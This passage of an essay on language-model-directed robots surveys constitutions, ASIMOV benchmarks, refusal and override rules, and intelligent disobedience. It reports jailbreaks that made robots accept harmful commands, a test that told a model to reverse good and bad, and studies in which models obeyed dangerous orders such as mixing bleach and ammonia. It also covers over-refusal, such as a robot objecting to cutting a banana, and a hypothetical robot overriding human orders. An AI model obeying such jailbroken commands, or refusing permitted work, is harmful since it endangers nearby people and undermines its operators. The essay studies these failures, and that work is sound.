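Sermanet and colleagues used their constitutions to check instructions one at a time. The model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the robot's situation and the instruction, then answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, the robot is a chef with a customer waiting, and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this was a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first.

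The check only produces an answer, so other software has to stop the robot. Sermanet and colleagues propose an independent "safety brain" between the main model and the robot's body that would check every command before it reaches the motors. They tested the checking but did not build the complete system, and they say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

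Researchers measured how often Gemini's verdicts matched human ones on ASIMOV, a benchmark that includes doctored photographs, scenarios based on hospital injury reports, and moral dilemmas. To imitate a model that someone has corrupted, they repeated the test after instructing Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal model | Model told to reverse good and bad | Average |
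|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the constitution's large average improvement comes from the corrupted model. With a normal model, the best constitution added about four percentage points. Even that may overstate its effect, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, and the researchers acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage. Asimov's laws, despite their faults, came within three points of a document some 800 times as long. The model evidently already has most of the common sense it needs, and written rules matter mainly when that common sense can't be trusted.

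Detailed rules withstand corruption better than general ones. To apply "be a good person", a model has to rely on its own idea of goodness, so reversing that idea reverses the verdict. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" hardly depends on that idea. But detailed rules also misfire more easily. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

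Sermanet and colleagues also looked at jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Other researchers had used them to make robots accept harmful commands in every setup they tried. Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving situations from that work, assumed the jailbreak had succeeded, and had a second model examine the resulting commands. It judged five of the seven correctly without rules or extra prompting, and all seven with the best constitutions. Seven cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the second model. A constitution also doesn't help when the robot has false information, for example that the box it is delivering contains a cake when it actually contains a bomb, because the robot then has no reason to refuse.

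### Recognizing danger in text, on video and in the robot's own body

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit the robot must respect. The scenarios and videos draw on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, and judge whether a proposed action would help.

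Given a written scenario, the leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, which matters more for a robot than naming the injury. The best scores were 74% for an action's effect on the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards.

On video, the accuracy of all the model families fell, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Models also had to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. At the 1.6 m/s that the safety standards assume, a person walks 1.2 m in that time, which is more than the minimum distance of 1.09 m in the earlier example of separation monitoring. A robot that relied on an estimate 0.75 seconds too late would stop its arm too late to prevent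 the injury.

The models did worst at respecting the robot's own physical limits. They had to point to objects that the robot could safely handle, given a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In one task, the gripper was a simple clamp that could not hold objects likely to rotate because their weight was off-centre. All three leading models chose an unsafe place to grip, which would be a basic error for an arm holding 3 kg of metal in front of somebody's chest.

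Jindal and colleagues found that models improved when they had more time to reason before answering, and that training on examples of such reasoning helped further. But the smaller, faster models suitable for running on the robot itself generally scored lower. A model that reasons at length may be fine for planning a medicine round but too slow to help when a person's hand appears beside a moving robot arm.

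The test also leaves out much of what makes ethics difficult. To get reliable answers, the researchers removed written scenarios on which their five human raters disagreed too much. That is sensible for a safety benchmark, because people should be able to agree that a child with a pill in his mouth is in danger. But a high score is little evidence of how a machine would handle cases in which decent people disagree, such as the resident who refuses her tablets. LaCroix's objection that dilemma benchmarks measure agreement with opinion is weaker for injuries than for moral conflicts, but a test limited to injuries also covers less of ethics.

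### From answering questions to giving orders

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to other software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new benchmark with it, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's other software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to a co-robot's work than labelling an injury, because an arm that asks the fitter before moving may never have to solve the dilemma.

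Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and let it resume work only when the area was clear. Factory arms with separation monitoring already do the same, and engineers can calculate how quickly those arms will react.

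Timing is still a weakness. In a separate test of finding key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Neither this result nor the one from ASIMOV-2.0 is good enough for stopping a robot arm next to a hand, and because the tasks differ, comparing them doesn't show whether models have got better or worse.

Google DeepMind's conditions of use are stricter than its announcements might suggest. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which describes the model and its limits, tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work. Its first example is healthcare, and the ban covers any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That excludes a robot giving out medicine in a care home, and probably a robot arm at a fitter's bench.

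*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. The benchmark examines a model under test conditions, but it does not certify the complete robot or settle what that robot is authorized to do at a particular site. This criticism supports *ARC*'s case for its own additional layers, but the gap is real. A model can pass the test and then be installed in a robot arm with a worn gripper, a camera facing the wrong way and a supervisor who knows the password.

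### Do these robots obey unsafe orders?

There is still little evidence about how newer models respond to dangerous commands. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions, known as doll, burner, toaster and brick, and measured how often each model refused. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object, but it does not list GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that did so.

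Acting correctly in a majority of trials is a low standard for a machine holding a blade. The instruction to cut up a doll is also easy to recognize as wrong. The supervisor's order to skip the slow-down is harder to recognize, because it mentions no violence and is dangerous only because of where the second worker's hand is. A model that refuses every time to cut up a doll could still obey the supervisor's order.

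The models are also getting better at physical work. In the same study's capability tests, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. A clumsy robot often fails to carry out a harmful order, so refusals matter more as robots become more skilled.

*LEASH* (2026) comes closer to testing real conduct with RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on physical robots. It also proposes a safety layer that puts three gates around the planner and can be fitted to almost any robot directed by a model. *LEASH* reports that this layer made robots safer both in simulation and on physical machines. The planner and all three gates share the same safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but if the policy omits a danger, all three gates can let it through.

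Unsafe compliance includes discrimination as well as physical danger. A robot might follow an order to serve residents with a foreign accent last, or to watch one worker more closely than the others because of his skin colour. ASIMOV-2.0 would not detect this, because it tests knowledge of injuries and physical limits. A care home that buys a robot because of its safety scores would still not know whether it treats residents equally.

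### Comparing the older and newer machines

| | Explicit program, such as a decision tree | Robot directed by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The same input normally gives the same decision | Depends on the prompt as well as the situation |
| Coverage | Usually one task, often with input that a person prepared | Almost any scene, but with frequent errors on video and physical limits |
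| Giving the actual reason | Engineers can trace the branch or clause behind the action | The model writes a reason, which may not be what produced the action |
| Formal verification | Possible for small programs with an agreed specification | Impracticable for the model, but possible for a simple program that limits it |

The difference in predictability is less clear-cut than the table suggests. LADYBIRD's decision tree is predictable once the robot has correctly identified what is in front of it, but its image recognition may not be. Winfield's robot followed a fixed formula and still dithered between two rescues, and its designers could discover this only by running it. Even so, an engineer can correct one branch of a decision tree and know that the others haven't changed, but has to rerun all the tests after adding a sentence to a constitution.

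The newer machines can mislead people most through their explanations. When a robot cites rule 29 of its constitution, it may be giving an after-the-fact explanation that would mislead an accident investigator. The citation still seems like a great improvement, because fewer than 35% of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed explained their output at all. One way to test it is to delete the cited rule and ask again. If the verdict stays the same, the rule was not needed to reach it. The experiment with reversed values shows that constitutions as a whole influence verdicts, but not that a particular explanation is true.

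Accuracy scores can also be misleading about how well a robot would perform on a working day. Suppose the robot arm checks 500 instructions a day, of which five are dangerous, and judges 90% of each kind correctly. On average, it misses one dangerous instruction every two days. It also objects to about 50 harmless ones a day, so roughly nine out of ten objections are false alarms. Within a week, the fitter would probably ignore the objections or ask for the check to be turned off. Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of dangerous cases than a normal shift does.

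The two approaches work better together. A language model can interpret an untidy scene, while a small program that engineers can verify limits what the robot does in response. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such an arrangement, with high-level reasoning about safety and separate lower-level systems for avoiding collisions. In the supervisor's case, the model could explain why the arm is staying slow, and the verified program would keep it slow even if the supervisor persuaded the model to speed it up. In the rescue, the model might recognize that the second worker is trying to free a pinned hand, which a distance sensor can't do, and tell her where to find the brake release. It should not move the arm itself until tests on real arms with realistic loads have shown how often it misjudges which direction frees the hand.

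## When may a robot refuse an instruction, and who may overrule it?

Nobody minds when a robot with an empty battery declines to fetch a tool. Refusal becomes controversial when the robot could carry out the order but its program decides that it shouldn't. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, put both kinds of refusal on one list. A robot should accept a directive only if it meets five conditions:

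1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Social role: its role obliges it to do this for this person.
5. Normative permissibility: doing it violates no principle the robot has to respect.

Briggs and colleagues defend the conditions on role and permissibility with three examples of robots that obey too readily. One follows a stranger in the street because he asks it to. Another is supposed to stay in the common area of a care home but follows a resident who wants help in her room. In the third, a contractor asks for one more plank and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The care-home example is less clear than the others, since the resident may need help urgently. That robot should at least ask her what is wrong before refusing because of its duties.

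### A promise to catch the robot

In simplified notation, Briggs and Scheutz's rule for role and permissibility is

*obliged(robot, X) ∧ ¬permitted(robot, not X) ⇒ goal(robot, X)*

The robot adopts X as a goal if it is obliged to do X and has no permission to leave X undone. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, unless only an administrator may set that goal. If X could harm anyone, including the robot, the robot has permission to leave it undone.

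This rule is stricter than it sounds, because the robot never accepts an instruction that it is permitted to refuse, whereas a person could still agree. "Possibly" covers remote risks as well as likely ones, and the rule treats a scratch on the robot like a crushed hand. However, as Ackerman explains in the IEEE Spectrum article *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, an action counts as acceptable if the robot doesn't know that it is dangerous. An arm that fails to detect the second worker's hand would therefore obey the supervisor without objecting.

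Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their system with a small humanoid Nao robot on a table. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When told to walk forward, it accepted the goal, but its walking routine then checked the sonar sensors, and the robot replied that it couldn't walk forward because there was no support ahead.

The person repeated the order. The robot had now stored the fact that support was missing, and it had a rule that walking over an edge could harm it. It therefore declined before trying to walk and said that walking was unsafe. The person promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked off the table at the next order.

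The person's promise to catch the robot changed its decision because the rule about edges allowed exceptions. Refusals should work this way when people and robots cooperate. As Ackerman points out, a robot that gives its reason lets the person supply whatever is missing. But the robot couldn't check whether the person was honest or quick enough to catch it. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, published in Scientific American, calls it "our credulous robot" and admits that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The article also describes a hypothetical disgruntled employee who tricks an industrial robot into causing havoc and makes it look like a malfunction.

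Suppose the supervisor tells the arm that the second worker will keep her hand clear. This assurance differs from the promise to catch the robot in two ways. The person at the table could catch the robot, but the supervisor doesn't control the second worker's hand. And if the assurance is wrong, the second worker gets hurt, not the arm or the supervisor. The arm should therefore accept an assurance only when it can check it, for instance by measuring that the hand has gone. The second worker's own word is better evidence than the supervisor's, but she may also misjudge how far the arm will swing.

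The demonstration was a proof of concept. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for refusals by hand and left systematic tests for later. They also showed the robot declining an order from somebody without the right social relationship to it. This check would help in another case they imagined, in which a prankster sends an elderly woman's care robot to buy him a pizza after she falls asleep on a park bench. It wouldn't help when a supervisor misuses real authority.

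### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs refuse orders as part of their job. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes how Eitan heard the signal at a familiar pedestrian crossing and told his dog Luna to go forward. She didn't move, and when he tried again she backed up slightly. Moments later, a motorcycle ran the red light. A training centre has an obvious reason to choose a story in which the refusal was justified, and it gives no figures for how often dogs refuse when the road is clear.

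Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that could do the same. Only about 2% of blind people work with guide dogs, and each dog costs over $50,000 and takes up to two years to breed, raise, train and place. The robot would have to refuse even "hop up", the usual command for urging on a dog that has stopped. Mirsky and Stone divide intelligent disobedience into five steps, shown here for a handler who wants to cross a road:

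1. The robot has standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants now, for example to reach a shop across the road.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get there, since there may be several crossings.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with the standing objectives.
5. If so, it mediates, by waiting, leading the handler to another crossing or ignoring the order altogether.

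A wheelchair that only refuses to hit a wall isn't showing intelligent disobedience, because it doesn't reason about where its user wants to go. By the same standard, a protective stop doesn't qualify. To qualify, the arm would have to recognize that the supervisor wants the part finished sooner and look for a safe way to do it, such as asking the second worker to step back.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, distinguishes rejecting a single command from objecting to the plan behind it. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognize that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. It would then suggest a different route before anybody was in danger. The robot has to predict the handler's plans correctly, because otherwise it would object to a harmless turn.

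Mirsky also describes six levels of autonomy, from a machine that follows a fixed sequence to one that runs itself, and says that disobedience should suit the level. At level 2, a robot vacuum refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its path. At level 3, a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing because it detects unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through the fence around its working area to carry explosives away from a fire. This is alarming, because a robot that mistook steam for smoke would also break the fence. Mirsky considers such disobedience uncommon today and beyond current technology.

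The scale is easy to apply inconsistently, even at level 1, the lowest level at which a machine can disobey. Mirsky says that at this level the user decides whether to accept a correction, yet one of her examples is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The program may well be better at grammar than the lawyer, but the lawyer may have dismissed the suggestion because the document quotes a badly written contract word for word.

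The guide dog is an appealing model partly because the dog and its handler want the same thing. Eitan wanted to cross the road alive, so Luna's refusal served his goal even though it went against his order. In the factory, the supervisor wants the part sooner, and someone else is in danger. Mirsky recommends studying disobedience first in fully cooperative settings, where the robot and its human teammates share all their objectives. A guide robot fits that description fairly well, but a factory where the supervisor and the second worker want different things does not.

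A robot can also refuse by waiting. *R-HTN* (2026), which presents a planning method for "rebellious" agents, cites Ira Chaleff's advice to "pause and assess", as a guide dog does when it waits for a safe moment to cross. The second worker's hand may be out of the way in two seconds, so the arm often only needs to wait before moving at full speed. Such changes can be hard to include in formal models. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), for instance, assumes an environment that doesn't change, though its conclusion acknowledges that a guide dog's environment usually does.

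### Reasons for refusing and the right to override

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask who should make the final decision after a robot refuses an instruction. They argue that a robot must give reasons whenever it refuses, and that people must be able to override at least some refusals because autonomous machines are sometimes wrong. This is a short position paper, and they haven't built the system.

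The robot would check, in order, whether an instruction is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it violates a moral, social or legal norm, and whether carrying it out would be efficient. The efficiency check covers cases where the robot has something more important to do or another robot is responsible. For example, a cleaning robot may leave a spill because a different robot is due to clean that floor later.

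Each kind of refusal needs different support. If a task proves impossible, the robot reports what it tried and what happened. If it refuses because of danger, it gives a safety analysis, and if it refuses for efficiency, it shows how its responsibilities rank. If the instruction would violate a norm, the robot has to name the norm and the reasons the norm exists. Slavkovik and colleagues want justifications that show why the robot couldn't have decided differently, which is more than explaining how it decided. That is hard for a robot directed by a language model, whose stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

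The user can answer through a separate channel. To override a refusal based on safety or efficiency, the user must prove their authority and accept liability. To override one based on norms, they must also argue the matter out with the robot. The table below gives the proposed rules, with an example of each.

| Reason for refusing | May the user override? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | There is no food in the house for a sandwich |
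| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A surgeon wants a risky approach |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | Driving off-road would damage a robot taxi |
| Unethical | Yes | Sending phishing emails |
| Antisocial | Yes | Playing loud music in a shared ward |
| Illegal | Yes | Making an illegal U-turn in an empty street |
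| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot is due to clean the floor |

The music example is invented. The others come from Slavkovik and colleagues, although they don't assign every example to a row themselves.

The checks take time, and a robot that questioned every order would be a nuisance. Engineers could give it a fixed list of orders to refuse, or have it check orders only under certain conditions, such as when an order interrupts another task. The robot could also check orders at random and learn which tasks, situations and users deserve scrutiny. This last method could cause serious problems in a factory, where the robot might learn to question orders from temporary workers more often simply because they ask for unfamiliar things.

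### Testing the override rules

The rules give the right answer for most everyday refusals. Overruling a robot doesn't help when the task is impossible, such as fetching food from an empty fridge. But a passenger whose life is in danger should be able to overrule a taxi that refuses to damage its suspension.

They are less convincing for danger to the user. Slavkovik and colleagues also use the guide robot as an example, and at first say that its handler should not be able to force it into the road. Later they argue that people should be able to override refusals meant to protect them, and the table follows this later view. The two positions are consistent only if the user has to understand the danger before overriding. A surgeon who orders a risky approach knows what could go wrong, but Eitan didn't know that a motorcycle was coming. The robot would have to tell him, and if there is no time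 for that, it should stay where it is.

A bigger problem is that one order can belong in several rows. Speeding up the arm next to the second worker is unsafe for her, probably unethical and possibly illegal. The supervisor may override a refusal on ethical or legal grounds, but not one on safety grounds. Slavkovik and colleagues don't say which row takes priority. If every applicable row had to permit the override, the ban on endangering others would hold. If the robot gave only an ethical or legal reason, the supervisor could force the order through.

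The phishing emails show a more serious flaw. Slavkovik and colleagues call an assistant that refuses to send them a conscientious objector. Under their rules, the user can override the refusal by arguing with the assistant and accepting liability, because the emails are unethical and illegal but don't physically endanger anyone. They also list their examples in order of how acceptable it is to override the refusal, from least to most. Taken literally, this order makes it more acceptable to force an assistant to send phishing emails than to force an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital, which is surely the wrong way round.

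In a care home, a manager might order a robot to read a resident's medical file to a curious nephew, or to record what the night staff say about the management. Such orders can do lasting harm without physically injuring anyone. Requiring the manager to argue with the robot offers some protection, since a manager who has to state the purpose of a recording may reconsider, and a log of the argument would help an investigator. But the resident and the night staff take no part in the argument, and they find out only after the robot has carried out the order.

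Slavkovik and colleagues ban overrides that endanger nearby workers because those workers, unlike the operator, can't consent to the risk. The resident and the people who receive the phishing emails can't consent either. If lack of consent justifies the ban, the ban should apply to serious harm of any kind.

There is a good argument against extending the ban on overrides that far. Almost any order affects somebody who hasn't agreed to it, and robots judge fairness and privacy less reliably than distance. A robot that misunderstood a confidentiality rule might refuse to give a paramedic a resident's list of medicines, and nobody could overrule it. It makes sense to extend the ban only to serious harms that people can define in advance, such as fraud or giving medical records to someone who has no right to see them. For less certain cases, an override could require approval from a second person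 who doesn't benefit from the order.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when these serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. It assumes that agents must obey the law themselves, so that principals can't profit by passing the harm on to others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except when its actions would violate the law.

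This rules out the phishing, but it also stops the taxi from making a harmless U-turn for a passenger who urgently needs a hospital, and it permits legal cruelty. The law is still a useful default, because people can look it up and a court can settle what it means. An emergency override for minor offences that endanger nobody would allow the U-turn.

### Can a user take over the liability?

Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. They propose that a person may make a machine violate a norm if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. One advantage is that the record of an override identifies who forced the robot to act, and that person can no longer claim to have relied on the robot to object.

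But a declaration on a control panel can't do everything the proposal needs. In most legal systems, two parties can agree which of them will pay for a loss, but their agreement doesn't normally bind an injured person who never signed it. The second worker could still claim against anyone the law holds responsible, whatever the supervisor accepted. European product liability law, for example, does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

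Criminal responsibility is even harder to transfer. A supervisor who orders an unlawful act may become guilty of it, but declaring that he accepts responsibility doesn't make everyone else innocent. If the manufacturer had sold an override knowing people would use it for fraud, a prosecutor might well investigate the manufacturer too.

Consent can also come from the wrong person. A supervisor might tell a temporary worker to enter the code and press "accept". The worker understands the risk and formally agrees to bear it, but only because they could lose their job if they refuse. Someone who accepts liability may also be unable to pay. If phishing emails cost 1,000 people 500 euros each, the user owes half a million euros, and the victims first have to find out who the user is.

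Being able to pay for a harm doesn't give a user the right to cause it. If it did, a rich company could afford to break more rules than a poor one. An override should therefore be used to record who is responsible, but not be treated as permission.

### The right to leave dangerous work

Workers can sometimes refuse orders too. The International Labour Organization's Occupational Safety and Health Convention of 1981 protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The convention binds only the countries that have ratified it. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work also protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger.

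Workers may refuse dangerous work mainly because an employer has no right to sacrifice their lives or bodies. This reason doesn't apply to a robot arm, because damage to the arm is a loss to its owner, who may decide that the job is worth it. Slavkovik and colleagues give a better reason for letting a machine protect itself, which is that a damaged robot may endanger the people around it, so an arm that refuses to lift an overload protects the fitter.

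Workers also need legal protection because their employers can punish them. A fitter who walks away from a dangerous machine may fear losing a month's pay. An employer can't threaten a robot with dismissal, but it can threaten the people who side with the robot. If the second worker presses a button to support the arm's refusal, or reports that the supervisor tried to override it, she needs the same protection as if she had refused the order herself.

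The argument from local knowledge applies better to robots. A person at a machine may see a danger that a manager in an office doesn't, and a robot arm's sensors may detect a hand that the supervisor has missed. How far this justifies a refusal depends on how good the sensors are. The law accepts a worker's reasonable belief that there is a danger even if it turns out to be mistaken, partly because people seldom risk their jobs without good reason. A robot risks nothing by refusing, so its refusal is weaker evidence of danger.

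The strongest parallel concerns danger to other people. The European directive also requires employers to make sure that workers who can't reach their superior can act against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others. It protects them from disadvantage unless they were careless or negligent. Preventing harm to others is a good reason for a robot to act too, even if it has no interests of its own. But this provision applies when the superior can't be reached, whereas the arm's supervisor is standing next to it and giving the dangerous order.

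A second comparison is with soldiers, who should refuse orders that would result in crimes against humanity, as *R-HTN* notes. This is partly because obeying would violate the soldier's conscience, and a robot has no conscience. But human refusal also limits what powerful people can do. A manager who wants to spy on the night staff or falsify a safety record usually needs help from somebody who may refuse. If robots do such work and obey every order, the manager no longer has to persuade anybody. This is a reason for some robots to refuse seriously harmful orders.

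A worker who steps away from the bench is usually out of danger, but a robot arm that stops helping is still holding 3 kg of metal in front of the fitter. The arm's right to refuse full speed therefore shouldn't include a right to let go.

### The case against refusal

Robots can refuse for bad reasons and obey when they should refuse. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent language models on five dangerous tasks. Only one, stabbing a doll, was openly violent. The others included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of orders to carry out the tasks with a simulated two-armed robot.

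On a real robot, six models that controlled the gripper's position refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that controlled the joints directly refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every written request but obeyed, or tried to obey, every time it controlled the real robot.

Missing information doesn't explain the difference. In simulation, the models refused no more often when Sun and colleagues told them what the objects were. In the 174 real trials where models complied with the burner order, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mentioned these hazards in writing. One model read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them in 18 of those 21.

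Models often refused because they were unsure what they were looking at. Of 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before any movement, 35 rested on the possibility that it was a real baby. That was a sensible precaution, but those refusals weren't based on a judgment that stabbing a doll was wrong. Another model refused half of its toaster trials under joint control because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool, which a person in the room could have confirmed.

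Each task in the study had only one wording, and another language model labelled the simulated trials. All the tasks were dangerous, so the results can't show how often these models refuse harmless orders. But they undermine the idea that a robot's willingness to refuse makes it safe. A supervisor who has seen a model refuse dangerous requests in conversation may check his own orders less carefully, and the same model may then obey a dangerous order when it controls a robot arm.

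Too much refusal is also a problem. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot can obey, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. In one written scenario, a supervisor orders a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Removing the option to obey when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance, as one would expect. But training methods designed for safety also made the simulated robots more prone to excessive caution.

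Their simulation adjusts the robot's refusal threshold according to the person's trust and mood:

*threshold = base value + a × (1 − trust) + b × (1 − mood)*

Trust and mood here run from 0 to 1, and the constants *a* and *b* set how much each matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and makes refusal more likely. But in one of the rule-based policies they test, the robot refuses when the estimated risk is above a threshold, so raising the threshold makes it refuse less often. If a bad mood raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, the robot would obey an order with an estimated risk of 0.55 that it would otherwise refuse. Whichever direction they intended, the supervisor's mood doesn't change the risk to the second worker's fingers. Mood may reasonably affect how a robot words a refusal, but it shouldn't affect how much danger the robot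 accepts for somebody else.

Their treatment of clarifying questions is more useful. In the simulation, asking for clarification halves the spread of the error in the robot's risk estimate. Asking won't always work so well in practice, but it often takes a few seconds and avoids both an accident and an unnecessary refusal. The robot should have asked whether the toaster was unplugged.

Even a correct refusal takes authority away from the person giving the orders. Mirsky observes that a robot may disobey its user while doing exactly what its developers programmed it to do, so authority moves to developers who aren't present. She wants human designers to keep ultimate control. That reassures the public more than it reassures a fitter, who can't call the designers when a robot arm refuses to turn a part. She also warns that attackers could override a robot's safeguards by exploiting its ability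 to disobey, so that ability needs guardrails of its own.

In care, a robot's refusal can become paternalistic. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Gordon Briggs notes that people who give risky orders may not know the danger, or may accept more risk than the designers would. Someone who doesn't know the danger needs information, but a competent adult who does know it is entitled to take many risks.

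A robot's refusal also matters more to someone who depends on the robot. If a robot refuses to bring wine, a person who can walk can get it from the kitchen, but a resident who can't leave her bed goes without. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that intelligent disobedience may conflict with a care system's duty to support autonomy, and hold the designers accountable for decisions the robot overrides.

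Most residents should therefore be able to overrule a refusal that protects only them. This rule is harder to apply to somebody with dementia, who may understand the risk of a short walk when asked in the morning but not when asked in the evening. The robot shouldn't assess her mental capacity from her tone of voice. Staff can agree in advance with her and her family which risks she may take, and the robot can call a nurse about the rest.

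An employer can also program its own interests into a robot and call them ethics. A warehouse robot might refuse to help a slow colleague because this would be "unfair to the team", when the real reason is the hourly target. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a related problem with software that buys things for people. The developer's definition of harmlessness can conflict with loyalty to the user, and a platform could instruct the agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more, so the buyer may pay too much and never notice.

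Giving reasons for a refusal helps if they are specific. A robot that refuses on moral grounds should have to name the rule, its purpose and who wrote it, and it shouldn't refuse on those grounds if it can't name a rule or a danger. People would respond differently to "The company set this target in March" than to "this would be wrong". Workers' representatives could then inspect the rules behind the refusals and challenge those that serve only the company.

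### The supervisor's order

The supervisor's order to skip the slow-down meets most of the conditions that Briggs and Scheutz set.

| Condition | Does the order meet it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, the arm knows how to move at full speed |
| Capacity | Yes, unless the slow-down is a protected safety function |
| Priority and timing | Yes, unless faster movement would disturb the fitter's work |
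| Social role | Only if the supervisor has authority over this setting |
| Permissibility | No, because the second worker could be hurt |

The company can settle the matter early by reserving the setting for an administrator, because the arm then has no obligation to obey the supervisor. This rule is simpler than moral reasoning and easier to check. If the supervisor is also the administrator, the decision depends on whether the instruction is permissible.

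Under the rules that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, the order is feasible but unsafe for another person, so the supervisor can't override the refusal, even by offering to accept liability. This is the right result, but it depends on the arm classing the order as unsafe. If the arm's program ignores injury risks below 1 in 50,000 and it estimates this risk at 1 in 100,000, the order passes the safety check. The only remaining objection might be that the order violates an agreement with the workers' representatives, and the supervisor could override that. Whoever sets the risk tolerance therefore decides whether the supervisor can override a refusal, so the supervisor shouldn't set it.

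Even if nobody may override the arm's refusals, people can still correct its mistakes without gaining the power to make it endanger somebody. If the arm refuses to speed up because it has mistaken a dangling glove for a hand, somebody can remove the glove, and the arm can then speed up. If the sensor is faulty, a technician can repair it and test the arm with nobody nearby.

A ban on overriding refusals that protect somebody else works badly when a part has pinned a fitter's hand. If a second worker orders the robot arm to lift the part, the arm refuses because lifting might injure the fitter further, and the worker can't override it. The fitter could, because the danger is to the person giving the order. This rule is reasonable while the fitter can see the hand and speak, but absurd if the fitter has fainted, because then nobody can override the refusal.

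The proposed rules cover the harm that obeying an order might cause, but not the harm that continues while the robot refuses. When someone is trapped, somebody has to compare the two. Until robots can do this reliably, the second worker needs a way to free the trapped hand that doesn't depend on the robot's own assessment of the harm, such as a brake release she has practised using with a loaded gripper.

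## How do people react when a robot says no?

A refusal protects the second worker only if the supervisor accepts it. He may instead repeat the order, look for an override or get the part moved some other way. Briggs and Scheutz expected that people might be able to override ethical robots, and wanted a way to stop them from doing so flippantly. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, they tested whether a robot can talk people out of an order.

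### A protest over a tower of cans

Students at Tufts University gave spoken orders to a small humanoid Nao robot. As each student arrived, the robot was putting the last can on a red tower, which stood near a yellow one and a blue one. It raised its arms in triumph and said it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time to build. The student then had to order it to knock down at least one tower, and preferably more.

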